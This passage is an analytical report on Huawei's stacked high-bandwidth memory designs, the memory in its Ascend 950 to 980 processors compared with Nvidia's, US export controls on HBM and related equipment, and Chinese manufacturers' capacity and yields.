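The link also affects heat more than the controllers do. A stack's controllers and their buffers together used about half a watt. With the 0.6-picojoule link, the hottest DRAM layer in a 16-layer stack rose from 85 to 89.5°C, and with the 0.3-picojoule link it fell to 82.8°C. These temperatures come from a simple thermal model with assumed starting values, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact numbers. Samsung also expects hot spots around the link and proposes a block that conducts heat away from them,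 which it says lowers the peak temperature by over 35%.

### A logic process for the base layer

Memory controllers don't need a process as advanced as the 4-nanometre one Samsung uses for its base die. Yogananda and Li estimate that the controllers and buffers for 32 channels take up 2.1 square millimetres at 14 nanometres. Huawei's 64 channels might need about 4.3. Even at 45 nanometres, where logic is nearly five times as large, the controllers and buffers would take up roughly 20 square millimetres, a small part of an HBM-sized chip.

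A fast link to the processor is a better reason to use an advanced process. The link takes up 4.9 square millimetres in the same study, and its energy per bit determines whether the stack runs hotter or cooler. According to ServeTheHome, newer logic processes also reduce the power and delay of the wiring between the TSVs and the PHY. With an older process, Huawei could use more lines at lower speeds, but they would take up some of the edge length it had saved.

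Either way, the stack needs wafers from two different kinds of production line, one for DRAM and one for logic.

### Custom base dies at other companies

Samsung has published the most detailed plan of the three big memory makers. *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시* (이, 2026) describes three phases that Samsung presented at Hot Chips in August. In the first, Samsung replaces the HBM PHY with a die-to-die link and moves the controllers into the base die. In the second, it adds sensors, self-test circuits, connections for external memory and some computation. In the third, called zHBM, it stacks the DRAM and the processor vertically, which removes the PHY, the die-to-die link and the silicon slab. Samsung estimates that four zHBM stacks with a 1,200-watt processor would save around 100 watts.

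A controller in the base die still needs a PHY to exchange signals with the DRAM layers. Samsung's ISSCC 2027 paper, scheduled after Huawei's, describes such a PHY. 李 writes that it is all-digital and uses a 4-nanometre process. An all-digital PHY consists mostly of standard logic-chip building blocks, which are easier to move to a new process than hand-tuned analogue circuits. This is probably practical because the signals only have to travel up the stack, not across the package.

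Rambus already sells an HBM4E memory controller that customers can put on a processor or a custom base die, with either a standard PHY or one for TSVs, according to Wccftech's *Rambus Intros Industry's Fastest HBM4E Memory Controller*.

SK hynix talked mainly about packaging and heat at Hot Chips, in contrast to Samsung's plans for the base die. But SK hynix is also involved in custom HBM, as a partner with Samsung and Micron on the design Marvell announced in December 2024. Micron has since told investors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will make its HBM4E base dies, both standard and custom.

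Nvidia, which buys HBM, announced its own version, NVHBM, in August 2026, with an Nvidia controller in the base die. Nvidia says it offers up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, uses 15% less power and frees up to 25% more area on the processor. In its technical blog, Nvidia gives the area figure as up to 30% and says the PHY and supporting circuits shrink by up to 67%. On Rubin, where those circuits take up an estimated 16% of the chip, a 67% cut would free about 11%, so Nvidia's higher figures must either apply to chips that use much more of their area for memory circuits or be calculated differently.

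Huawei has not published comparable savings. Its design, like these plans, puts the controllers in the stack, but Marvell's plan changes only the base die, not the DRAM layers. The title of Huawei's paper suggests a more thorough redesign that also changes the number of channels and how the layers are joined.

### Giving up interchangeable parts

The JEDEC standard fixes the interface between the stack and the processor, so a company can use HBM from any of the three makers with the same processor. Ahmad and colleagues describe the fixed interface as good for compatibility but bad for power, performance and area. A custom stack works only with processors that have the matching link, and if its only supplier has problems, the customer has no replacement ready.

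Samsung is preparing for a market with more of these products. Kim Kyung-ryun, a Samsung executive in charge of DRAM development, said in October that the company would move from making a few standard memories to making many kinds in large volumes, and would design them jointly with customers (권, 2026, *삼성전자 “AI 메모리 사업 전략 전환…고객 맞춤 넘어 '공동 개발' 추진*). This suits Samsung because a customer who helps design a memory is less likely to switch to SK hynix.

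Nvidia wants to avoid the supply problem by having several memory makers offer the same NVHBM. Its customers would then depend on Nvidia instead. Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, sees NVHBM as a way for Nvidia to extend its influence to the memory of other companies' AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that Nvidia offers it only to partners that design custom chips. The first partner is Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, for its Trainium4 processor, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack*.

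Huawei has less to lose from dropping the standard HBM interface because it can't buy HBM from the three big makers anyway. But if a future Ascend processor had Huawei's own link and no standard HBM PHY, it couldn't use ordinary HBM from another Chinese supplier either. Low bonding yields would then hold up the processors as well as the memory. Huawei could include both interfaces as insurance, but it would lose much of the die area and edge space it had saved.

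## The memory in Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei's AI processors used Korean memory before the company had its own memory design. The Ottawa research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, and found an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

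Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, writes that the 910C has 128 GB of memory, and TrendForce gives its bandwidth as 3.2 TB/s. Epoch AI describes Huawei's stock of Samsung memory as mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E. Eight of those stacks make 128 GB, and each would have to deliver 400 GB/s to reach the total bandwidth. That takes about 3.1 Gb/s on each of its 1,024 connections, which is within HBM2E's range.

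Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had collected about 13 million foreign stacks by the time US controls on HBM took effect. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the last of the stacks to go into processors in 2026.

### Two memories for one compute chip

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the replacements on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. According to his speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute chip but different memory. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT, for decode and training, has HiZQ 2.0. Xu also promised HBM of Huawei's own design for every processor on the roadmap, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

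Xu said the 950DT would have 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. He gave no such figures for the 950PR in the speech, but Epoch AI lists it at 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. Xu also said that the new chips would have double the memory bandwidth of their predecessors, but this doesn't fit the 950 series. The 950DT has only 25% more bandwidth than the 910C, and the 950PR has half as much as the 910C.

For prefill, the slower memory is good enough. Xu put the compute chip's speed at 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Take the model with 70 billion one-byte weights again, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so at full speed the arithmetic takes

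2 × 70 billion × 2,000 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 0.28 seconds.

Reading the weights once takes 0.044 seconds on the 950PR and 0.0175 on the 950DT. The processor can do this while it calculates, so both versions finish processing the prompt in about 0.28 seconds. Arithmetic remains the limit on the 950PR for any prompt longer than about 310 tokens. In decode, the ceiling for a single user is 57 tokens per second on the 950DT but only 23 on the 950PR.

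An operator who uses the two chips together has to send each conversation's intermediate results from one to the other. Huawei says the chip's connection to other processors runs at 2 TB/s, which Epoch AI interprets as 1 TB/s in each direction. At that speed, sending 2 GB of results would take 2 milliseconds, much less time than the prefill takes.

Recommendation systems are a less obvious match for slow memory because their reads are scattered. Another change helps with this: the Ascend 950 can read memory in blocks of 128 bytes, while earlier Ascends read 512 bytes at a time. If a program needs scattered 128-byte entries, the 910C uses only a quarter of what it reads, so its 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth delivers 0.8 TB/s of useful data. The 950PR could deliver its full 1.6 TB/s, provided that its DRAM opens rows quickly enough.

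Xu called HiBL 1.0 a low-cost memory, more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, but gave no price. Nobody was selling HBM4E yet when he made the comparison.

### What the two memories probably are

Huawei has not described how it builds either memory. Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense and has more in common with LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, though it doesn't rule out a custom design somewhere between the two. In an unconfirmed image said to show the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the compute chips for HBM. CXMT was also producing a lot of LPDDR and very little HBM in early 2026. HiBL 1.0's low bandwidth is perhaps better evidence than the image, since 128 GB of the older HBM2E delivers twice as much.

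HiZQ 2.0 looks more like ordinary HBM. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that the 950DT has room for four stacks. To reach 144 GB and 4 TB/s, each stack would have to hold 36 GB, the capacity of a 12-layer stack, and deliver 1 TB/s. With 1,024 connections per stack, each connection would have to carry 7.8 Gb/s, which is between the speeds of HBM3 and HBM3E. These per-stack figures are a reconstruction, since Huawei has not published the number of stacks or their interface width.

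### What Huawei had shipped by late 2026

The 950PR arrived on time. Epoch AI reports that it was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026 and cites a plan to ship 750,000 that year, half of the 1.5 million Ascend processors that Epoch expects in total.

The evidence is less clear for the 950DT, which is due in the fourth quarter. On 10 September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) still described it as a future product. Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000). A news report on the US radio station WDEZ's website links higher prices for Chinese AI processors to the cost of foreign HBM on the grey market. If all HiZQ 2.0 came from Chinese factories, grey-market prices would affect the 950DT only indirectly.

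A week later, Huawei announced that it had deployed over 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, large groups of processors that work as one machine, according to 董静 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, a report for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Xu had described the SuperPoD as a system of up to 8,192 950DTs, but most of the deployed systems must be much smaller or use the 950PR, so the announcement doesn't show that the 950DT was already shipping in volume. Even with 1,024 processors each, the size of a machine Huawei exhibited in July, 1,000 SuperPoDs would contain over a million processors, and Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026.

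In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, although no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. The report doesn't settle the matter either, because Huawei also counts HiBL 1.0 as HBM.

Since the speech, Huawei has also listed a 950DT with 96 GB of memory and the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that this is the version shipping in 2026. If it has four stacks, each would need 8 layers instead of 12.

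The smaller memory reduces performance even though its bandwidth is unchanged. If a model's weights take up 70 GB and each user's conversation takes up 2 GB, the 144 GB version has room for 37 users and the 96 GB version for 13. When both are full, the 96 GB version runs more steps per second (42 against 28) but produces only about 540 tokens per second in total, compared with about 1,030 for the 144 GB version.

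### The Ascend 960 comes forward

Xu's roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, and Huawei's April slides, *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), kept that date. On 17 September 2026, David Wang, another rotating chairman, announced that the 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The new schedule moves the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one.

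The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which cites The Register. The capacity is the same as in the 2025 plan. Xu described a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s with 4,460 TB of memory, or 288 GB per processor.

The 9.6 TB/s bandwidth is higher than Xu's speech implied. Xu promised twice the bandwidth of the Ascend 950, which would be 8 TB/s, and at least a further 1.5-fold increase for the Ascend 970. ServerNews lists the 970 at 14.4 TB/s, exactly 1.5 times 9.6, so Xu was probably rounding down and the target hasn't changed.

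### Comparison with Nvidia

The last column of the table divides bandwidth by capacity, which gives the number of times per second the processor could read its entire memory.

| Processor | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 128 | 3.2 | 25 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 128 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Ascend 950DT (due late 2026) | 144 | 4.0 | 28 |
| Ascend 960DT (planned, early 2027) | 288 | 9.6 | 33 |
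| Ascend 960PR (planned, third quarter of 2027) | 192 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Ascend 970 (planned, 2028) | 288 | 14.4 | 50 |
| Ascend 980 (planned, 2029) | 384 | 38.4 | 100 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 28 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 22.0 | 76 |

The 950DT has half the capacity and bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300. The 960DT would match Nvidia in capacity and have 20% more bandwidth than the B300, but only 44% of Rubin's. Even the 970, coming about two years after Rubin, would have less bandwidth than Rubin.

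Nvidia's next step is hard to predict because memory is scarce for everyone. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the Rubin Ultra in 2028 is 31 TB/s and 256 GB, which is less memory than today's Rubin has. Epoch AI also mentions reports of versions with as little as 192 GB. By the middle estimate, Huawei's 980 would overtake the Rubin Ultra in 2029 if it arrives as planned, though Nvidia expects to be selling the generation after Rubin by then.

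Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT and the B300 may both provide 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, assuming the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, the 950DT would provide only about 0.11 GB/s per dollar.

Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. A full SuperPoD of 8,192 950DTs would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 33,000 TB/s, compared with roughly 1,600 TB/s for Nvidia's system of 72 Rubins. A model benefits from this only if software can divide the work so that the processors rarely wait for one another. Epoch AI points out that traffic between distant parts of the SuperPoD shares links that can become congested.

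### The report that Huawei still needs Korean memory

In November 2026 the US technology publication The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory. It also reported that Huawei had asked some of them to obtain the memory themselves because Chinese makers could not produce enough. Its sources were smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know the company's supply chain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report for The Next Web, which has not verified it. Samsung and SK hynix said they follow the export rules, and SK hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

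Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. That is a good reason to doubt any conclusion about the scale of the smuggling, but it matters less for the claim about what Huawei told its customers, who would know this first-hand.

The 960DT's published figures are also close to what standard memory would provide. Eight 36 GB stacks of HBM3E would hold its 288 GB. They would reach its 9.6 TB/s if each stack delivered 1.2 TB/s, or 9.4 Gb/s per connection, a typical speed for HBM3E. Nvidia's B300 also gets its 288 GB from eight stacks.

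This doesn't rule out HiZQ, which unnamed online sources expect in the 960DT, according to ServerNews. If Huawei designed HiZQ to use the same interface as HBM3E, it could put its own stacks in some processors and Korean ones in others. Customers could supply their own memory only if the processor accepted standard stacks.

The price would give Huawei a reason to leave the purchase to them. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, presumably a single stack, now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight would cost $32,000, nearly as much as Huawei was asking for a whole 950DT. If the report is right, most 960DTs will not have the Huawei-designed HBM that Xu promised for every new Ascend.

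### Whether the ISSCC design belongs to this line

No published source connects the 4,096-bit design with HiBL, HiZQ or any particular Ascend. A rough calculation makes the 960DT look like a candidate. At an assumed 4 Gb/s per connection, one stack would deliver 2,048 GB/s, so the processor would need

9,600 ÷ 2,048 = 4.7 stacks,

or five in practice. Five stacks would fit around a processor easily. But the pin speed is a guess, and a different guess gives a different number: ten stacks at 2 Gb/s, or three at 8 Gb/s. Many kinds of memory would pass the same test, including the eight stacks of HBM3E. The calculation shows that the design could supply the bandwidth, and nothing about whether Huawei plans to use it.

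The 288 GB capacity is harder to reach. At the 12 to 20 GB per stack estimated earlier, five stacks would hold only 60 to 100 GB. Reaching 288 GB would take 24 stacks of 12 GB. Each stack would then have to deliver only 400 GB/s, or 0.8 Gb/s per connection, which is slower than the first HBM of 2013 and would make the wide interface pointless. Huawei could avoid this by using very large layers. Four 80 GB stacks, like those in the language model accelerator described earlier, would be enough at 4.7 Gb/s per connection.

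The dates also make the 960DT less likely to use the ISSCC design. Huawei plans to launch the processor in the same quarter as the conference, so its memory should already be in production. Moving a launch forward by nine months is also much easier with existing memory than with memory that depends on a new bonding process. If customers really can supply their own Korean HBM, the processor must have a standard interface, and a stack with its own controllers and a custom link would not fit it.

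The design makes more sense for later processors. The next table shows the pin speed that each interface width would require if each processor had eight stacks, as the B300 does.

| Processor | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Gb/s with 1,024 connections | Gb/s with 2,048 | Gb/s with 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | 1.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 970 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 980 | 4.8 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 9.4 |

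The 970 needs more bandwidth than HBM3E's 1,024 connections per stack can provide, but HBM4's 2,048 would be enough even below that standard's pin speed. Epoch AI similarly concludes that Huawei expects to have memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. The 980 would need 2,048 connections to run faster than the 17 Gb/s in Samsung's ISSCC paper, whereas 4,096 could run at HBM3E's speed. A chip that Huawei measured in 2026 could plausibly lead to a product in 2029, though this reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of eight stacks.

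Each of the 980's eight stacks would have to hold 48 GB, which is again too much for five ordinary layers. Twenty smaller stacks, each holding 20 GB and running at 4 Gb/s per pin, would provide 400 GB and 41 TB/s, slightly more than the 980 needs, but they would not fit along the processor's edges.

The memory might fit on top of the processor. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has argued that doubling a chip's width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections, so memory bandwidth falls behind. If the memory sits directly above or below the processor, the space for connections grows as fast as the space for arithmetic. Huawei's roadmap has no Ascend with stacked logic before 2030, but the company could start stacking memory on a single layer of logic earlier.

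## Export controls and who could manufacture the design

Huawei has to find a manufacturer for the new memory before any Ascend chip can use it. US export rules restrict both the finished HBM that Chinese companies can buy and the machines they could use to make their own.

### Which memory the US rule covers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, introduced the controls on HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, so Chinese companies had about four more weeks to buy HBM.

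The rule identifies HBM by its bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack.

It controls any memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. If the stack has its own package, the area of the package counts. Take a stack with the HBM4 standard's 2,048 GB/s and the dimensions of SK hynix's HBM4, 12.8 by 11 millimetres:

2,048 ÷ (12.8 × 11) = 14.5 GB/s per square millimetre,

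about seven times the limit. The Bureau wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Ordinary memory is far below. A DDR5 chip with 16 data connections at 9.2 Gb/s delivers about 18 GB/s, and even if it measured only 50 square millimetres, its density would be about 0.4.

The Bureau limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that suppliers could not avoid the rule by selling more, smaller stacks, since halving both a stack's area and its bandwidth leaves the density unchanged. Designs that depart from the JEDEC standard are also covered, because the rule applies to any DRAM above the limit, including DRAM fixed to a logic chip that serves as its control interface. If Huawei's stack had the same area as SK hynix's, its 4,096 connections would exceed the limit at only 0.55 Gb/s each, about half the pin speed of the first HBM.

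The rule also covers HBM made abroad with US technology, software or tools, so it can apply to the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix. By default, the Bureau refuses a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, and grants one to foreign companies operating there. An exemption lets companies from the US and certain allied countries send less advanced HBM to packaging plants in China if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. For a stack of 100 square millimetres, that means less than 330 GB/s, which includes HBM2 but not HBM2E. For some of these plants, the exporter has to count the stacks that come back inside finished chips and investigate any difference of more than 1% from the number shipped.

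The Bureau issued these controls as an interim rule and has since amended parts of it. In November 2026, TechNode still described US restrictions as preventing the three big makers from supplying HBM to Chinese customers, and すまほん!! cited the December 2024 rule as background to Huawei's own designs.

The limit on HBM exports does not stop Huawei from using stacks that a Chinese factory makes for it. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the bigger obstacle to producing them in China.

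### Machines and DRAM factories

The US Commerce Department placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The department also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members need licences to receive many US goods.

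Two of the controlled machines are important for stacked memory, and one of them etches the holes for TSVs. The rule covers machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, if they also etch more than 7 micrometres per minute and do so evenly across the wafer. A hole 5 micrometres wide just meets the 10-to-1 ratio in a 50-micrometre layer, but in a 30-micrometre layer its ratio is only 6 to 1. Huawei could perhaps use less capable machines if it made the layers thinner or the holes wider, but thin silicon cracks more easily and wide holes leave less space for memory cells.

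The other machine exposes the buried TSVs after grinding, a step that a five-layer stack needs several times. It detects when to stop and corrects for uneven grinding.

The rule also covers foreign machines that contain a chip made with US technology or tools, so buying from outside the US does not easily avoid the controls. The Bureau tells exporters to treat any machine with at least one chip as a warning sign. The rule exempts suppliers in listed countries that can impose their own controls, so those governments largely decide whether their suppliers' machines can be exported.

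The rule also redefined advanced DRAM, since the US restricts supplies to factories that make it. The old definition was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, where half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip. The new one was a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. An ordinary DRAM cell covers about six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. At 18 nanometres this gives

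6 × 0.018² = 0.0019 square micrometres,

so little changed for ordinary cells. But a cell with an upright transistor can fit into four squares. At 20 nanometres it would measure 0.0016 square micrometres, which was acceptable under the old definition but not under the new one.

The density limit is aimed at stacking, because density is calculated as the capacity of the whole stack divided by its footprint. A stack of four 24-gigabit layers with a footprint of 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.96 gigabits per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. Huawei's stack would therefore count as advanced even if each of its layers used old technology. The Bureau tightened both limits in January 2025.

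### Who could make each part

Huawei has named no manufacturer for any part of the stack. The candidates in this table are inferences from what the companies already do.

| What Huawei needs | Possible supplier (inferred) | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers with TSVs | CXMT | China's leading DRAM maker, already working on HBM3E | Low HBM yield and little spare capacity |
| Logic wafer | SMIC or another contract chipmaker | Memory controllers don't need an advanced process | A fast link to the processor is harder |
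| Wafer bonding | XMC, YMTC or CXMT | Experience of joining wafers | Four bonds in a row |
| Bonding and polishing machines | Foreign suppliers or Chinese toolmakers | Chinese toolmakers are investing in hybrid bonding | Precision and reliability in volume production |

XMC is a contract manufacturer in Wuhan that offers wafer bonding. YMTC, also in Wuhan, makes flash memory by bonding a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of logic.

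The DRAM is probably the hardest part to find elsewhere. CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures that 李 cites. Its ordinary products wouldn't be suitable, because each layer of Huawei's stack needs TSVs, copper pads and, if there are four DRAM layers, 1,024 data connections. CXMT would have to make a special wafer for Huawei, using capacity that could otherwise go to its own memory, which is already in short supply.

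Several companies would probably have to work together, and they would also have to agree on who pays if the last bond fails, since that would ruin good silicon from both the DRAM maker and the logic maker. Huawei could take on that risk itself, but the memory would become more expensive.

Chinese toolmakers are trying to close the gap in equipment. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding as Huawei looks beyond transistor shrinking* that the country's largest toolmakers are buying their way into hybrid bonding, which the Dutch companies Besi and ASML are also pursuing. This may save them years of development, but memory manufacturers will still want to see the machines work on thousands of wafers.

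China's memory industry initially depended heavily on US equipment. In *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, Patel, Koch and Xie of SemiAnalysis (2024) estimated that CXMT would spend $7 billion on DRAM equipment in 2024, including $3.8 billion with American companies. They also expected CXMT to ship HBM3E in mid-2025, which was more than a year too early. Export controls may have caused some of that delay, but HBM is difficult to make even for companies that can buy any equipment.

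### What Chinese companies have bonded so far

The closest published evidence for Huawei's process is CXMT's ISSCC 2027 paper. It describes a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip with vertical transistors whose gates wrap around the channel, and wafer-to-wafer hybrid copper bonding. Patel and colleagues reported that in December 2023 CXMT showed transistors of this kind at an 18-nanometre half-pitch. CXMT took about three years to get from a research device to a complete memory chip.

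SK hynix has a similar paper at the conference. According to 李, SK hynix makes the memory cells and the surrounding circuits on separate wafers and then joins them, while CXMT uses a different structure and process. If CXMT's chip also consists of two wafers, it needs only one bond. CXMT's paper makes the company a more plausible partner for both the bonding and the DRAM, but like Huawei's paper, it reports a research result.

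Huawei's phone processor may be better evidence of volume production. The ISSCC title calls it a "Hybrid-Bonded LogicFolding Flagship Mobile SoC with Full-Chip Intra-Module Partitioning". A system on a chip (SoC) combines a phone's main processing circuits. "Intra-module partitioning" suggests that Huawei splits individual circuit blocks between layers. Two circuits that would be a millimetre apart on a flat chip could then be micrometres apart, one above the other.

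Huawei aims to shorten connections under what it calls its Tau scaling law, named after the Greek letter engineers use for signal delay. According to 王, Huawei published the law in May 2026 and proposed logic folding as one way to cut signal travel time. In July, Sohail (2026) reported in *Huawei Reveals Hybrid Bonding Process For The Kirin 2026's 3D Stacking Design* on a Huawei paper about the bonding process for its next phone processor. すまほん!! mentions the Kirin 9050 Pro in connection with the ISSCC phone paper.

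If Huawei is selling such a processor in large numbers, someone is already doing hybrid bonding for it at scale. But a two-layer chip is much easier to make than a five-layer one. If each bond succeeded 90% of the time, bonding failures would ruin 10% of two-layer chips and 34% of five-layer stacks. The phone processor also doesn't need DRAM wafers, so it is little evidence of Huawei's ability to get them, which is the weakest part of its supply chain.

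Huawei's voltage regulator and clock circuit papers also involve stacking, judging by the words "3D-Stacked" and "3D-Friendly" in the titles IT之家 lists. The memory design therefore looks like part of a wider stacking effort, and Huawei could reuse what it learns about bonding and cooling.

### CXMT's HBM3E

CXMT's conventional HBM gives a better idea of what Chinese factories can make today. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", which means early production runs before a process is fully proven, and suggested mass production could follow in 2027.

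Reuters gave the first yield figures for CXMT's HBM3E on 28 October. Its two unnamed sources said 20 to 30% of the chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30% of chips work*). One source expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and an updated one meant to improve the yield.

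At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make four stacks to get one that works, while SK hynix has to make about 1.4. CXMT therefore needs roughly 2.8 times as much silicon for the same output, before accounting for any difference in chip size.

Huawei's design could suit a supplier in this position. Its wide interface makes up for slow pins, and its short stack has fewer layers that can fail. If CXMT's 25% yield applies to stacks of eight DRAM layers and a base die, and the losses are spread evenly over those nine pieces, a five-piece stack with the same loss rate per piece would yield 46%. That estimate is optimistic for Huawei, because a company that bonds whole wafers can't remove the bad chips first, and hybrid bonding leaves less room for error than solder.

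### How far memory limits Chinese AI processors

Counterpoint puts SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. These rounded shares total 101%, leaving no visible share for Chinese manufacturers. The gap is specific to HBM, since China's CXMT has 10% of the wider DRAM market.

Huawei could build at most roughly 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs in total from its stockpile of foreign HBM, based on Epoch AI's estimate of foreign stacks. This assumes that Huawei's share is 80%, or 10.4 million stacks, and that each processor uses eight. Once those stacks run out, production will depend on Chinese memory, smuggled HBM, or slower types such as HiBL.

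How many processors CXMT could supply depends on its wafer capacity as well as its yield. As an illustration, a million Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each would need four million working stacks. Assume eight DRAM layers per stack, 500 chips per wafer, and that the yield applies to finished stacks:

| Yield | Stacks to build (millions) | DRAM chips (millions) | DRAM wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
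| 25% | 16.0 | 128 | 21,300 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 46 | 7,600 |

With a fixed number of wafers, raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple the number of processors. A memory maker can often improve its yield faster than it can build a factory, so current output is a poor guide to output a year or two later.

Other signs also suggest that memory is holding production back. Reuters' sources said Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX joined Huawei in raising AI chip prices in September as memory became more expensive. Popa adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. These reports make a shortage very likely, but they don't show how many more processors the companies could have built with enough HBM. The supply of advanced logic chips may also limit production.

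### A substitute in the making or a shortage that remains

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the HBM controls to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported memory. Some coverage of Huawei's paper suggests that the controls are also driving China to replace that memory. TechNode, summarising Bloomberg, writes that the restrictions increase the pressure on local companies as stocks of foreign memory shrink. The analysts in Hsiao's report consider denser stacking one of the few ways left for Chinese companies to narrow the performance gap.

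DIGITIMES' *先進製程受阻改攻封裝* (2026) likewise describes Huawei as turning to packaging because the controls have blocked its progress in advanced chip processes. According to its headline, Huawei's paper has put South Korea on alert. Samsung and SK hynix have no legal HBM sales to Huawei to lose, so the threat to them is later competition for other customers. CXMT's growing share of the ordinary DRAM market gives them some reason to take that threat seriously.

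Other reporting emphasises that the paper changes little for now. 李 stresses the steps that remain between a paper and a product, and 王 says large-scale production of Chinese HBM still faces difficulties. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's decision to the domestic memory shortage and notes that China is trying to add capacity while facing restrictions on importing critical equipment, which a new design can't replace.

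The two views are compatible because they concern different periods. The shortage is limiting Chinese companies in 2026, and a hybrid-bonded substitute would take years to reach volume production. The views differ more on whether the controls caused the effort. The Bureau itself wrote that Chinese leaders had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, so some of this research would probably have happened without the controls.

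The controls have had a clearer effect on demand. If Chinese AI companies could freely buy HBM3E from SK hynix, few would choose a CXMT version that costs more and performs like the previous generation. Because they can't, CXMT has customers for its early, inefficient production, which gives it a chance to improve its yield.
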